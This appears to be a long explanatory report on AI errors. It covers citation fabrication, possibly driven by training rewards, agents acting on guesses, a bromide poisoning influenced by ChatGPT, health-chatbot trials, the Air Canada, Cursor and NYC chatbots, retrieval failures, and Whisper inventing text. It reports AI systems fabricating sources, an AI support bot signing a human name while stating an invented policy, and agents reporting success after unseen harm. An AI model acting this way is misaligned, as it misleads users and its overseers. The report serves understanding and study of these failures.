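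Kalai and colleagues show that popular tests favour guessing, but not that those tests made any particular model guess. This missing causal link is the weakest part of the argument. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for evidence by asking twelve openly available models, at different stages of training, 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some of the questions had no correct citation. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8 per cent in models with only pretraining to 56.7 per cent in those with further training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the further-trained models, but not in the others. A simple automated judge, given only surface features of the citations and not whether the works existed, preferred the further-trained models' output 86 per cent of the time because that output contained more citations.

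These results fit the idea that training rewards whatever looks well supported. They also fit the idea that further training simply teaches models to follow instructions, including instructions to supply citations. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it did not. His conclusion about whether reward is the cause is "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

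There is better evidence that the wording of a request can affect how readily a model guesses. In experiments on the small open model GPT-OSS-20B, *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) found that praising caution in the prompt reduced confident errors, while praising competence increased them. The paper adds that an abstention invites human review, whereas confidently wrong code can crash a pipeline.

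### What a guess does inside an agent

When an agent guesses, the guess becomes part of the text from which the model generates its next command. The model can then rely on the guess as much as on a fact that a tool returned. By Gupta's account, every `move` command in the Gemini CLI accident relied on the missing folder in this way. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that later tool calls and transactions can amplify a hallucination.

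A model can express doubt in prose, for example by writing that the folder "should" now exist, but it can't express that doubt in a command. Windows carries out `move` in the same way whether the model was 60 or 99 per cent sure.

The agent may never find out what effect its guess had, because it sees only what its tools return, and many commands return nothing when they succeed. Suppose it deletes a folder it thinks is a spare copy, but a billing program on another machine needs that folder at the end of the month. The agent reports success and moves on, and a customer is the first person to notice the problem.

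The penalty calculation applies to commands as well as answers. If an agent gains 1 point for deleting the right folder and loses 99 for deleting the wrong one, it should be more than 99 per cent sure before it acts. SWE-bench's pass-or-fail score does not measure whether an agent is this careful, because a harmful change to the software scores the same as no change. A request for clarification also scores zero.

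### Small error rates over a long task

Even a reliable agent will probably make a mistake if the task is long enough. If each step goes wrong with probability e, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing n steps without an error is

(1 − e)ⁿ

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

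An agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right has only about a one-in-three chance of completing a 100-step task without an error. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, it would need to err only about once in a thousand steps.

The steps in real tasks are seldom independent. One false premise can spoil many later steps, as the missing folder did for each of Gupta's files, so errors cluster. If an agent averages one error per 100-step task but its errors come ten at a time, about nine tasks in ten will have no errors and the tenth will have ten. The formula then overestimates how many tasks fail and doesn't measure how bad each failure is.

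Agents also notice and correct mistakes. A programming agent that runs its code and gets an error message can try again, so a wrong step need not make the task fail. If the agent catches and repairs nine errors in ten, a 1 per cent error rate leaves 0.1 per cent of steps with a lasting error, and the chance of finishing 100 steps without one rises from 37 to 90 per cent. For this to work, the mistake must produce a sign the agent can see, and the step must be reversible. A failed test meets both conditions. The deleted billing folder gives the agent no sign, and if nobody kept a backup, the agent could not restore the folder even if it noticed the mistake.

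## Health advice without its context, and a bromide poisoning

People who follow bad advice may also see no sign of the mistake until it has seriously harmed them. One man ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months after consulting ChatGPT, and then spent three weeks in hospital. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025) describe his illness in detail in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, but they never saw his conversation with ChatGPT.

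### The poisoning and the false chloride reading

The 60-year-old man went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history, and at first he said he took no medicines or supplements. He was very thirsty but distrusted the water that staff offered him. Within a day he was seeing and hearing things that were not there. After he tried to escape, the hospital held him involuntarily and gave him an antipsychotic.

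His blood tests gave the doctors their first clue. The chloride reading was 126 millimoles per litre, well above the normal range of 98 to 108. Doctors can check such a reading with a sum called the anion gap:

gap = sodium − (chloride + bicarbonate)

The patient's anion gap was 141 − (126 + 36), or −21. Blood has no net electric charge. Sodium carries most of the positive charge, and chloride and bicarbonate carry most of the negative charge. The gap is normally positive because the calculation leaves out other negative ions. A gap as low as −21 suggested that one of the readings was wrong.

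The hospital's laboratory measures chloride with an electrode that also responds to high levels of bromide. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* explains that bromide and chloride ions have the same charge and a similar size. The electrode therefore counted the man's bromide as chloride and gave a falsely high reading. His doctors attributed another abnormal result to a shortage of chloride, so his actual chloride level was probably low.

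Bromide's similarity to chloride also makes it poisonous. It passes through the channels that chloride uses in nerve cells and disrupts the brain's electrical activity. Bromide poisoning, or bromism, was once common because many over-the-counter remedies contained bromide salts. Eichenberger and colleagues write that it may have contributed to up to 8 per cent of psychiatric admissions in the early twentieth century. American regulators removed bromide from such products between 1975 and 1989, and few doctors now expect to see a case.

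The doctors consulted a poison control centre and ruled out the other likely explanations. A separate test then measured the man's bromide at 1,700 milligrams per litre, about 230 times the upper limit of the reference range (0.9 to 7.3). With intravenous fluids, his blood results returned to normal over the three weeks and his psychosis faded. He came off the antipsychotic before he went home, and he was still well two weeks later.

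### What ChatGPT may have told him

Once he had improved, the man said he had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for his health, and had been surprised to find only advice about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college, so he decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride from his diet. He bought sodium bromide online.

According to Eichenberger and colleagues, the man had read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". It is unclear whether he read the part about cleaning or the doctors added it as their own guess. If they added it, he may have had no hint that the swap had nothing to do with food.

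The doctors inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The answer included a statement that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This test shows what that version could produce, but the man may have worded his question differently and received a different answer.

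Al-Sibai, in *Man Follows ChatGPT's Advice and Poisons Himself*, describes a similar test that the news site 404 Media ran soon after the case became public. When 404 Media asked what can replace chloride, ChatGPT suggested sodium bromide among other substances. It asked for more context this time, but gave no warning. Al-Sibai does not name the version of ChatGPT. Nobody seems to have published a test of the question on a named newer model, so it is unknown whether current versions would warn the man.

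Two later accounts make the chatbot's role sound more certain than it is. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) says the man swapped the salts "following advice from the AI chatbot". Live Science describes the doctors' test as a question about removing chloride from the diet, although the question the doctors reported did not mention diet. Neither account offers new evidence about the original conversation. *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*, by contrast, says it is unclear whether the chatbot told the man to make the swap.

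### Three possible diagnoses

The man falsely believed he could safely eat sodium bromide in place of salt. The conversation is missing, so it is unclear what the system took to be true.

| What may have happened | False belief behind the answer | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| He asked a bare chemistry question, as his doctors later did | The question had nothing to do with food | Input failure, because his purpose was out of view, and checking failure |
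| He mentioned his diet, and the answer still offered bromide | People can safely eat sodium bromide instead of salt | Knowledge failure, or inference failure if the system lost track of the diet |
| The answer presented the swap as one for cleaning, and he tried it in food | None | None by the system, since the man drew the wrong conclusion himself |

The doctors' test makes the first possibility the most plausible. That possibility also passes the working test, because the same answer would have been harmless and useful to someone treating a swimming pool. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical products, but the substitution was dangerous for his purpose.

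The harm in this case is much better established than the false belief, since there is little evidence that ChatGPT relied on any particular belief about his purpose. Its answer noted that context matters, so it may have left his purpose open. If so, the fault was the missing warning.

In all three versions, the AI system could have asked "What do you want to use it for?", which the man could have answered in a few seconds. A warning that sodium bromide is poisonous to eat would have taken him even less time to read, and it would have helped whatever he had asked. Without the question or the warning, the error led to harm because he could easily buy the compound online and for three months nobody noticed what he was eating.

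### Was the chatbot a minor cause?

In Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025), the psychiatrist S. Packer argues that news reports overplayed the chatbot's part. Bromism has many other sources, and Packer once treated a man who got it by drinking six or seven bottles a day of Bromo-Seltzer, a stomach remedy. Other patients became ill from Dead Sea salt or litres of cola. Because the man in the ChatGPT case distilled his own water, Packer suspects that he already had paranoid tendencies or an unhealthy preoccupation with pure food.

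Those other cases show that people can poison themselves with bromide without a chatbot's help, but not that this man would have done so. He had searched for advice on removing chloride and found only material on sodium, so ChatGPT apparently gave him the idea of using bromide. A chemistry textbook could have done the same, but Eichenberger and colleagues think it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have mentioned sodium bromide to someone looking for a salt substitute.

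Packer's suspicion about the man's earlier state of mind is harder to assess. Packer writes that the man distilled his water because he feared contamination, but the case report gives no reason for this. An existing preoccupation with food might explain why he began such an extreme diet, but it would not cast doubt on the poisoning, given his bromide level and his recovery once he stopped taking bromide.

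The man contributed a great deal to his own poisoning. He conceived the experiment, applied a fact about chemistry to his meals and continued while he developed acne, insomnia and unsteadiness. The chatbot was probably necessary for the outcome but far from sufficient, which fits the word "influenced" in the case report's title.

When the case became public, OpenAI referred Live Science to its terms, under which people should not use its services to diagnose or treat a health condition (*Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*). Those terms would have given the man little protection, because he was not ill when he began and may have thought his question was about chemistry or food.

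### A trial with members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well chatbots usually serve people who ask about their health, which a single poisoning can't show. Their paper, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, reports a randomised trial led from Oxford with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right response to each. Four other doctors listed the illnesses that might explain the symptoms.

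Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios. They had to choose one of five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the illnesses they had considered. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers.

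When Bean and colleagues gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant illness in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right response in 56.3 per cent. Participants who used the same models named a relevant illness in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group was no worse at choosing the right response and was better at naming a relevant illness, with 1.76 times the odds of success.

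The transcripts show where some of the information went missing.

| Model | Named a relevant illness when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The models did worse in conversation partly because people left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. A patient who doesn't know which symptoms matter can easily omit the important one. The man with bromide poisoning may similarly have left out that he meant to eat the bromide.

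Participants were also not good at picking out the right suggestion from the models' replies. The models suggested an average of 2.21 illnesses per conversation, of which only 34 per cent were correct, and participants' final lists were barely more accurate, at 38.7 per cent. The models' advice was inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

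Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant illness in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than the real people did. The simulated results also did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A developer who tested a health chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore overestimate how much it would help the public.

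Nobody in the trial was ill, so it measured poor decisions rather than injuries. The participants described symptoms they had read about, and someone in real pain might describe them better or worse. The models are also old, because Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026. Such delays are normal in this field. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that randomised trials had tested models that were a median of 21 months old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but are unsure whether the people using them will do any better.

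### Health chatbots and search summaries in 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for the public, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well it judged the urgency of a patient's condition. They wrote 60 case descriptions, varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms, and collected 960 responses. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52 per cent), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

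That figure covers only two emergencies, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In 128 other responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health made no such error. Its explanations for the asthma cases suggest an inference failure. ChatGPT Health identified raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, then discounted the danger partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

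The test also required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues examined how much these rules mattered in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). They used other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region. In an asthma case of their own, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer freely. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

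When Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the original emergency cases, the models underestimated the urgency in 17 per cent of responses under the original rules and in 50 per cent when they answered patient-style messages freely. But every free answer counted as an error had recommended same-day care, which the scoring treated as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many free answers also told the patient to seek emergency care if a further check gave a bad result. Same-day care may still be too slow for someone whose breathing is failing, so some of these answers may still be errors. But the scoring makes 52 per cent a poor estimate of how often health chatbots miss emergencies.

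More recent models still make this kind of error. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared chatbots' answers to patients' questions about breathing problems. On the 50 high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 8 per cent of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16 per cent and Grok 4.1 in 22 per cent. A chatbot's stated confidence may not help a patient spot these errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots underestimated 23 psychiatric emergencies and reported high confidence every time.

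Chatbots seem particularly weak on questions about diet, like the bromide question. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) describes a study in which Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five chatbots in February 2025. Two experts judged 49.6 per cent of the answers problematic, meaning they could plausibly lead someone to ineffective treatment or harm if followed without professional guidance. Nutrition was the worst of the five topics. The Straits Times' *AI chatbots are pretty bad at dishing out health advice* reports that 32 per cent of answers to open-ended questions were highly problematic, compared with 7 per cent for closed ones. Tiller and colleagues worded their questions to draw out bad answers, so ordinary questions would probably produce fewer.

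OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released to free users in May 2026, does substantially better on health questions than the version released in March. The evaluations are OpenAI's own, and they score the model's replies rather than what people do after reading them. Even rare errors matter because more than 200 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, a figure that The Spokesman-Review's *AI chatbots give misleading medical advice 50% of the time, study finds* attributes to OpenAI. If one in a million of them poisoned themselves as a result, there would be 200 poisonings a week. Nobody has reported anything close to that, so either such outcomes are much rarer or doctors seldom trace them to a chatbot.

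AI summaries in search results can also leave out context, and people may read them without choosing to use a chatbot. In January 2026, The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* reported that Google's AI Overviews, which appear above the search results, had wrongly advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Android Authority's *Google AI Overviews pulled over wrong medical advice* describes another summary that listed normal ranges for liver tests without explaining that they vary with age, sex and ethnicity. A reader could wrongly conclude that a worrying result was normal. Google then removed the summaries for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests", according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026). It kept AI summaries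 for other health searches.

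## Chatbots that misstate their own organisation's rules

An organisation that runs a customer-service chatbot usually has the correct version of its own rules, so it can check the chatbot's answers more easily than a patient can check medical advice. Air Canada had the right rule on its website when its chatbot gave a passenger, Jake Moffatt, the wrong one. Moffatt took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, and won. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers heard the case and set out the facts and his reasons in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

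### The 90-day answer and the page behind the link

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. Moffatt's screenshot shows the chatbot answering that a passenger who needed to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to another page of the airline's website. According to that page, the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

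Moffatt also rang the airline that day, and an employee estimated the reduced fare at about $380 per flight (all sums in Canadian dollars). There is no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply for it. Relying on the chatbot's answer, Moffatt booked the flight to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a flight home for $845.38.

Moffatt applied for the reduced fare on 17 November and was still emailing the airline in February, when an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The employee pointed out the link and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still could not agree on a refund.

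The false belief was that passengers could claim the bereavement fare after travelling. The case passes the working test because the answer would have been harmless and useful if the airline had accepted such claims.

### How the tribunal decided

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground. Rivers treated the complaint as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. Moffatt had to show that each was more likely true than not.

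| What Moffatt had to prove | Why the claim succeeded |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | The airline was providing a service to a consumer |
| Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The answer contradicted the airline's own web page, and an employee had admitted that the words were misleading |
| It made the statement negligently | The airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate |
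| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at the full fare |

Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another, or why they should trust the linked page more than the chatbot.

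The airline also argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that a chatbot is just a part of the company's website and that the company is responsible for everything on the site. The phrase "separate legal entity" is his summary, and the decision does not quote the airline using it. The airline's argument would have been hard to accept even without that interpretation, since it would also excuse a company for what its human staff tell customers.

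A third defence relied on the airline's tariff, the terms of its contract with passengers. It failed because Air Canada did not supply the relevant part of the tariff. The decision therefore leaves open whether a clear contract term would have protected the airline.

Rivers calculated the damages by comparing what Moffatt had paid with the bereavement fare for the same flights. Air Canada offered no evidence of that fare, so he accepted the $380 estimate and added taxes and charges.

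| | Paid | Due at the bereavement fare |
|---|---|---|
| Vancouver to Toronto | $794.98 | $474.23 |
| Toronto to Vancouver | $845.38 | $505.25 |
| Total given in the decision | $1,630.36 | $979.48 |

The difference is $650.88. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, the award came to $812.02. The decision contains two small errors, both in the airline's favour. The two fares Moffatt paid actually add up to $1,640.36, and the parts of the first bereavement fare ($380, $62.12 and $22.11) add up to $464.23. Without these errors, the damages would have been $670.88.

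Lawyers differed on how important the ruling was. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, called it a milestone but also an incremental step, because earlier law had already dealt with people's liability for automated tools they had programmed in advance. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other specialists in private law, described it as a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially, but he expected it to be the first of many similar cases. The tribunal's reasoning is short, partly because the airline did not explain its main argument.

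### An outdated script or an invention?

The tribunal's decision does not show why Air Canada's chatbot was wrong. The airline gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was.

The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many customer-service chatbots still chose from replies that staff had written in advance. The employee's remark about updating the chatbot could fit either a chatbot of that kind or a language model. Later writers have often been less cautious. In *A customer support AI went rogue*, Goldman (2025) relays the view of a security company's chief executive who counts Air Canada's among "hallucinating AI chatbots", which the tribunal's record doesn't establish.

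If the chatbot used a script, it correctly delivered stored text that was wrong. That would be a knowledge failure, perhaps because the airline had changed its policy without updating the script. Every passenger who triggered that reply would have received the same wrong answer, and a single edit would have fixed it.

If a language model wrote the answer, editing the policy page would not have helped, because the page was already correct. The model may not have received the page (an input failure) or may have misread it (an inference failure). Its answers could also have varied from one passenger to the next. The airline would then have needed to test many wordings of the question, or to send passengers who asked about refunds straight to the policy page.

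In either case, there was also a failure to check the answer. In a minute or two, somebody at the airline could have compared it with the page it linked to. Moffatt could have too. The law firm Lerners writes that Moffatt did not look at the page, although the decision does not mention this.

### Cursor's login policy that did not exist

In April 2025, customers of Cursor, an AI-assisted program for writing code, found that it logged them out when they switched between computers. Some wrote to the company's support address and received a reply signed "Sam". According to eWeek, Sam explained that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Sam was an AI system, and the company had no such rule.

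Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company behind Cursor, wrote that customers were free to use several machines and that the reply was an error by a "front-line AI support bot". His explanation appears in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which reproduces much of a report by The Register. The logouts apparently came from a race condition (a fault that depends on the exact timing of events) that created unwanted sessions on slow connections.

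Truell said the policy did not exist, and if so, an outdated script could not explain the error. The bot had to explain a fault that the company's engineers had not yet diagnosed, and it gave a plausible reason instead of saying it had none, as language models tend to do when they lack a fact. It is not publicly known which documents the bot could search, but a search for the rule should have found nothing, and that was a reason to pass the question to a person.

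The reply carried a human name and no AI label, which made the error worse because customers had no particular reason to doubt it. It also made matters worse by describing a fault as intended behaviour, since customers who believed this had little reason to report the fault. The harm was modest. Goldman mentions reports of customers cancelling their subscriptions, and Truell said the company had refunded the developer who raised the problem and now labels AI replies to support emails.

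### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City's chatbot for business owners gave unlawful advice even though the city had built it on official documents. The city launched it in October 2023 as part of MyCity, an overhaul of its digital services. THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes the announcement's promise of "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages".

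Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested the chatbot in 2024. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts that its answers would have led employers to take a cut of their workers' tips and landlords to discriminate against tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. The chatbot also said businesses could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and failed to give the correct minimum wage. These were answers to reporters' test questions, so they show errors in a live public service rather than harm to a particular worker or tenant.

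The chatbot's answer about tips linked to a page that did not address the question, according to Boing Boing's *New York City's AI chatbot advises businesses to steal tips from workers* (2024). State labour law prohibits employers from keeping any part of an employee's tip. One plausible explanation is that the chatbot's search found a page on a related subject and the model generated the rest of the answer without a source, but only the system's logs could confirm this.

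The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, alluded to the Air Canada case during a panel discussion and said, "That can't happen to government." After the reporters published their findings, the city added a warning to double-check the chatbot's answers using the links provided and not to treat those answers as legal or professional advice.

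Rivers had held that Air Canada's customers did not have to double-check its chatbot, but his decision mentions no such warning, so it does not settle how much protection a warning gives. The warning could also fail as a safeguard, because a business owner who followed the link in the answer about tips would have found nothing there to correct the answer.

Eric Adams, then the mayor, defended the chatbot and promised it would improve. The city improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer. In January 2026 Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February.

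### How retrieval works and where it breaks

Organisations now commonly use retrieval to keep a language model to their own rules. The system looks up relevant documents for each question, so the model doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. In a typical system:

1. Software splits the organisation's documents into short passages and indexes them.
2. When a customer asks a question, a search selects the passages that look most relevant.
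3. The system places those passages in the model's input, next to the question.
4. The model writes an answer based on them, often with links to the sources.

*Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that retrieval significantly reduces hallucination as long as the search can find a correct source. Often the search can't find one. For instance, no help page could have explained Cursor's logouts, because nobody had yet identified the cause. In such cases the model should decline to answer. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) calls answering anyway an "abstention failure".

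The search may also find an outdated document, such as last year's refund rule. One remedy is to date the whole collection. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a support system that searches only the latest snapshot of LinkedIn's help pages.

Documents can also conflict, as Air Canada's chatbot and web page did. If both texts had been in one collection, a model might have received either or both, with no indication of which was in force. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, lists conflicting documents among the causes of hallucination, along with passages that are on topic but don't contain the answer. It cites a finding that legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated at rates of up to 33 per cent, despite their vendors' claims.

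Even when a model is given the right passage, it can misread the text or add to it from its training. Those additions can be hard to spot in answers about an organisation's rules. The model has learned from many companies' terms and conditions, so it can supply a plausible rule that is common elsewhere, such as a limit on devices.

### Measurements from 2026

Wang and colleagues replayed 100 past support conversations several times and counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any factual claim that the retrieved articles did not support. Three ordinary retrieval set-ups gave hallucinated answers 4.8 to 6.2 per cent of the time, compared with less than 0.1 per cent for LinkedIn's full system, which has stricter instructions to rely on the articles.

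The second figure is uncertain partly because LinkedIn was testing its own product and used another language model to mark the answers. In a separate check on 100 support chats, the automated marking agreed with human labels 87 per cent of the time. That agreement is too low to confirm an error rate below one in a thousand. The measure also misses errors caused by outdated articles, because an answer that repeats a wrong article counts as supported.

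In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested how three commercial retrieval products respond when their documents don't contain the answer. They gave each product the same 1,000 documents and asked it the same 1,000 factual questions, three times each. Eighteen of the questions had no answer in the documents, so the right response was to decline. Following the analysis by Kalai and colleagues, they also gave 1 point for each right answer and deducted 4 for each answer that was wrong or that the documents could not support.

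| Product | Right answers, all questions | Average score with the penalty | Answered when the documents had no answer | Of those, factually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 0.86 | 12 of 54 | 6 |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.79 | 53 of 54 | 33 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 0.77 | 9 of 54 | 6 |

Gemini answered the most questions correctly and almost never declined, despite instructions to decline when the documents gave no answer. All three products were right at least 97 per cent of the time when they answered, so a buyer looking only at that figure would not see the difference.

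Many of the unsupported answers were right because the questions were about public facts, which a model can learn in training, unlike a company's private refund rule. Eighteen questions are too few to estimate rates precisely, and Do Rosario and colleagues work for CustomGPT.ai, although its product had the lowest penalised score.

Chatbots can fail even when they have the right documents. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, built a simulated bank whose support agents had to work from about 700 linked documents. In March 2026 the best models completed about 25.5 per cent of the tasks. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that the best models reached only about 40 per cent when the researchers put the necessary documents directly into the input. Newer models may do better, and not every failure was a false statement, since the tasks also included changes to customers' accounts.

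GOV.UK Chat uses the British government's published guidance to answer questions. Its developers report in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) that accuracy has risen from 76 to 90 per cent, and that inaccurate answers often cover only part of the question.

Chatbots can also mislead by giving incomplete answers. *New GOV.UK chatbot*, by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), describes mixed results from putting common tax questions to the chatbot in May 2026. In one case, reported by the magazine Tax Adviser, LITRG asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 would have to repay the winter fuel payment, a state benefit, and the chatbot said no. But repayment depends on the person's total taxable income, so a pensioner who also receives rent might have to repay it. The chatbot went on to refer to the relevant guidance, but a reader could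 easily have stopped at the first sentence.

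## Speech recognition that writes words nobody said

Speech-recognition software sometimes adds whole sentences that nobody spoke, and they can read as smoothly as the rest of the transcript. Anyone who doubts a transcript has to check it against the recording, which may no longer exist. The best-studied example is Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022. Other companies have built products on it, including a tool that writes notes for doctors.

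The false belief in these cases is that the speaker said the added words. The cases pass the working test because the transcript would have been accurate and useful if the speaker had said those words.

### How Whisper turns sound into text

Whisper gets from a recording to a transcript in five steps:

1. It divides the recording into stretches of 30 seconds and fills up any shorter stretch with silence.
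2. It converts each stretch into a spectrogram, a grid of numbers that shows how strong the sound is at each pitch from moment to moment.
3. The encoder, a neural network, turns the grid into another set of numbers that represents the sounds in their context.
4. The decoder, a second network, writes the text piece by piece as a language model does, but it uses the encoder's numbers as well as the text so far.
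5. When the decoder picks a marker that means "end", the software moves on to the next stretch.

The probability that the decoder gives to a passage is a product:

P(text | sound) = P(word 1 | sound) × P(word 2 | word 1, sound) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2, sound) × …

Each factor depends on the sound and on the words already written. When somebody speaks clearly, the sound nearly determines the next word. During a pause, the sound doesn't point to any particular word, so the choice depends mostly on the words already written. The decoder should then choose the end marker. If it picks a word instead, that word influences the next choice, and the decoder can go on to write a sentence.

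In one recording, a speaker retelling a fairy tale broke off after "Cinderella danced with the prince and...", and Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) suggests that such phrases come from YouTube. It cites press reports that OpenAI had used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos as training text for GPT-4. Those reports don't show that Whisper itself was trained on the videos, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

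### Running every recording twice

Koenecke and colleagues ran the first large outside test of whether Whisper invents text. They used recordings from AphasiaBank, an archive of interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group who do not. The interviewees described pictures, retold fairy tales and talked about their lives. The test covered nearly 40 hours of speech from 437 people, divided into 13,140 segments, each about a sentence long and averaging ten seconds.

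To find the invented text, Koenecke and colleagues ran every segment through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. They expected real speech to come out much the same both times and invented text to differ. A program picked out the segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and ran longer than a human's transcript. The researchers then reviewed these by hand. One segment came out like this:

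| | Text |
|---|---|
| What the speaker said | pick the bread and peanut butter |
| How both transcripts began | Take the bread and add butter. |
| What Whisper added in April | In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter. |
| What Whisper added in May | Take 2 or 3 sticks, dip them both in the mixed egg wash and coat. |

The first line of the transcript contains ordinary mishearings, such as "take" for "pick". The recipe steps match no sound at all.

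The review confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4 per cent of the total. Each of these was transcribed twice, and 312 of the 374 transcripts contained invented text, so 125 segments must have had invented text both times. Something in those recordings evidently caused the failure, even though the invented words differed between runs.

Much of the added text was harmless, such as loops of the same few words. But 38 per cent of the 312 transcripts contained at least one of three kinds of harmful content.

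| Kind of content | Share of the 312 | What the speaker was describing | Part of what Whisper added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes | 19% | A boy taking an umbrella | "he killed a number of people" |
| False names, relationships or health conditions | 13% | A rescuer on the way | "at least one worker who sustained critical shock" |
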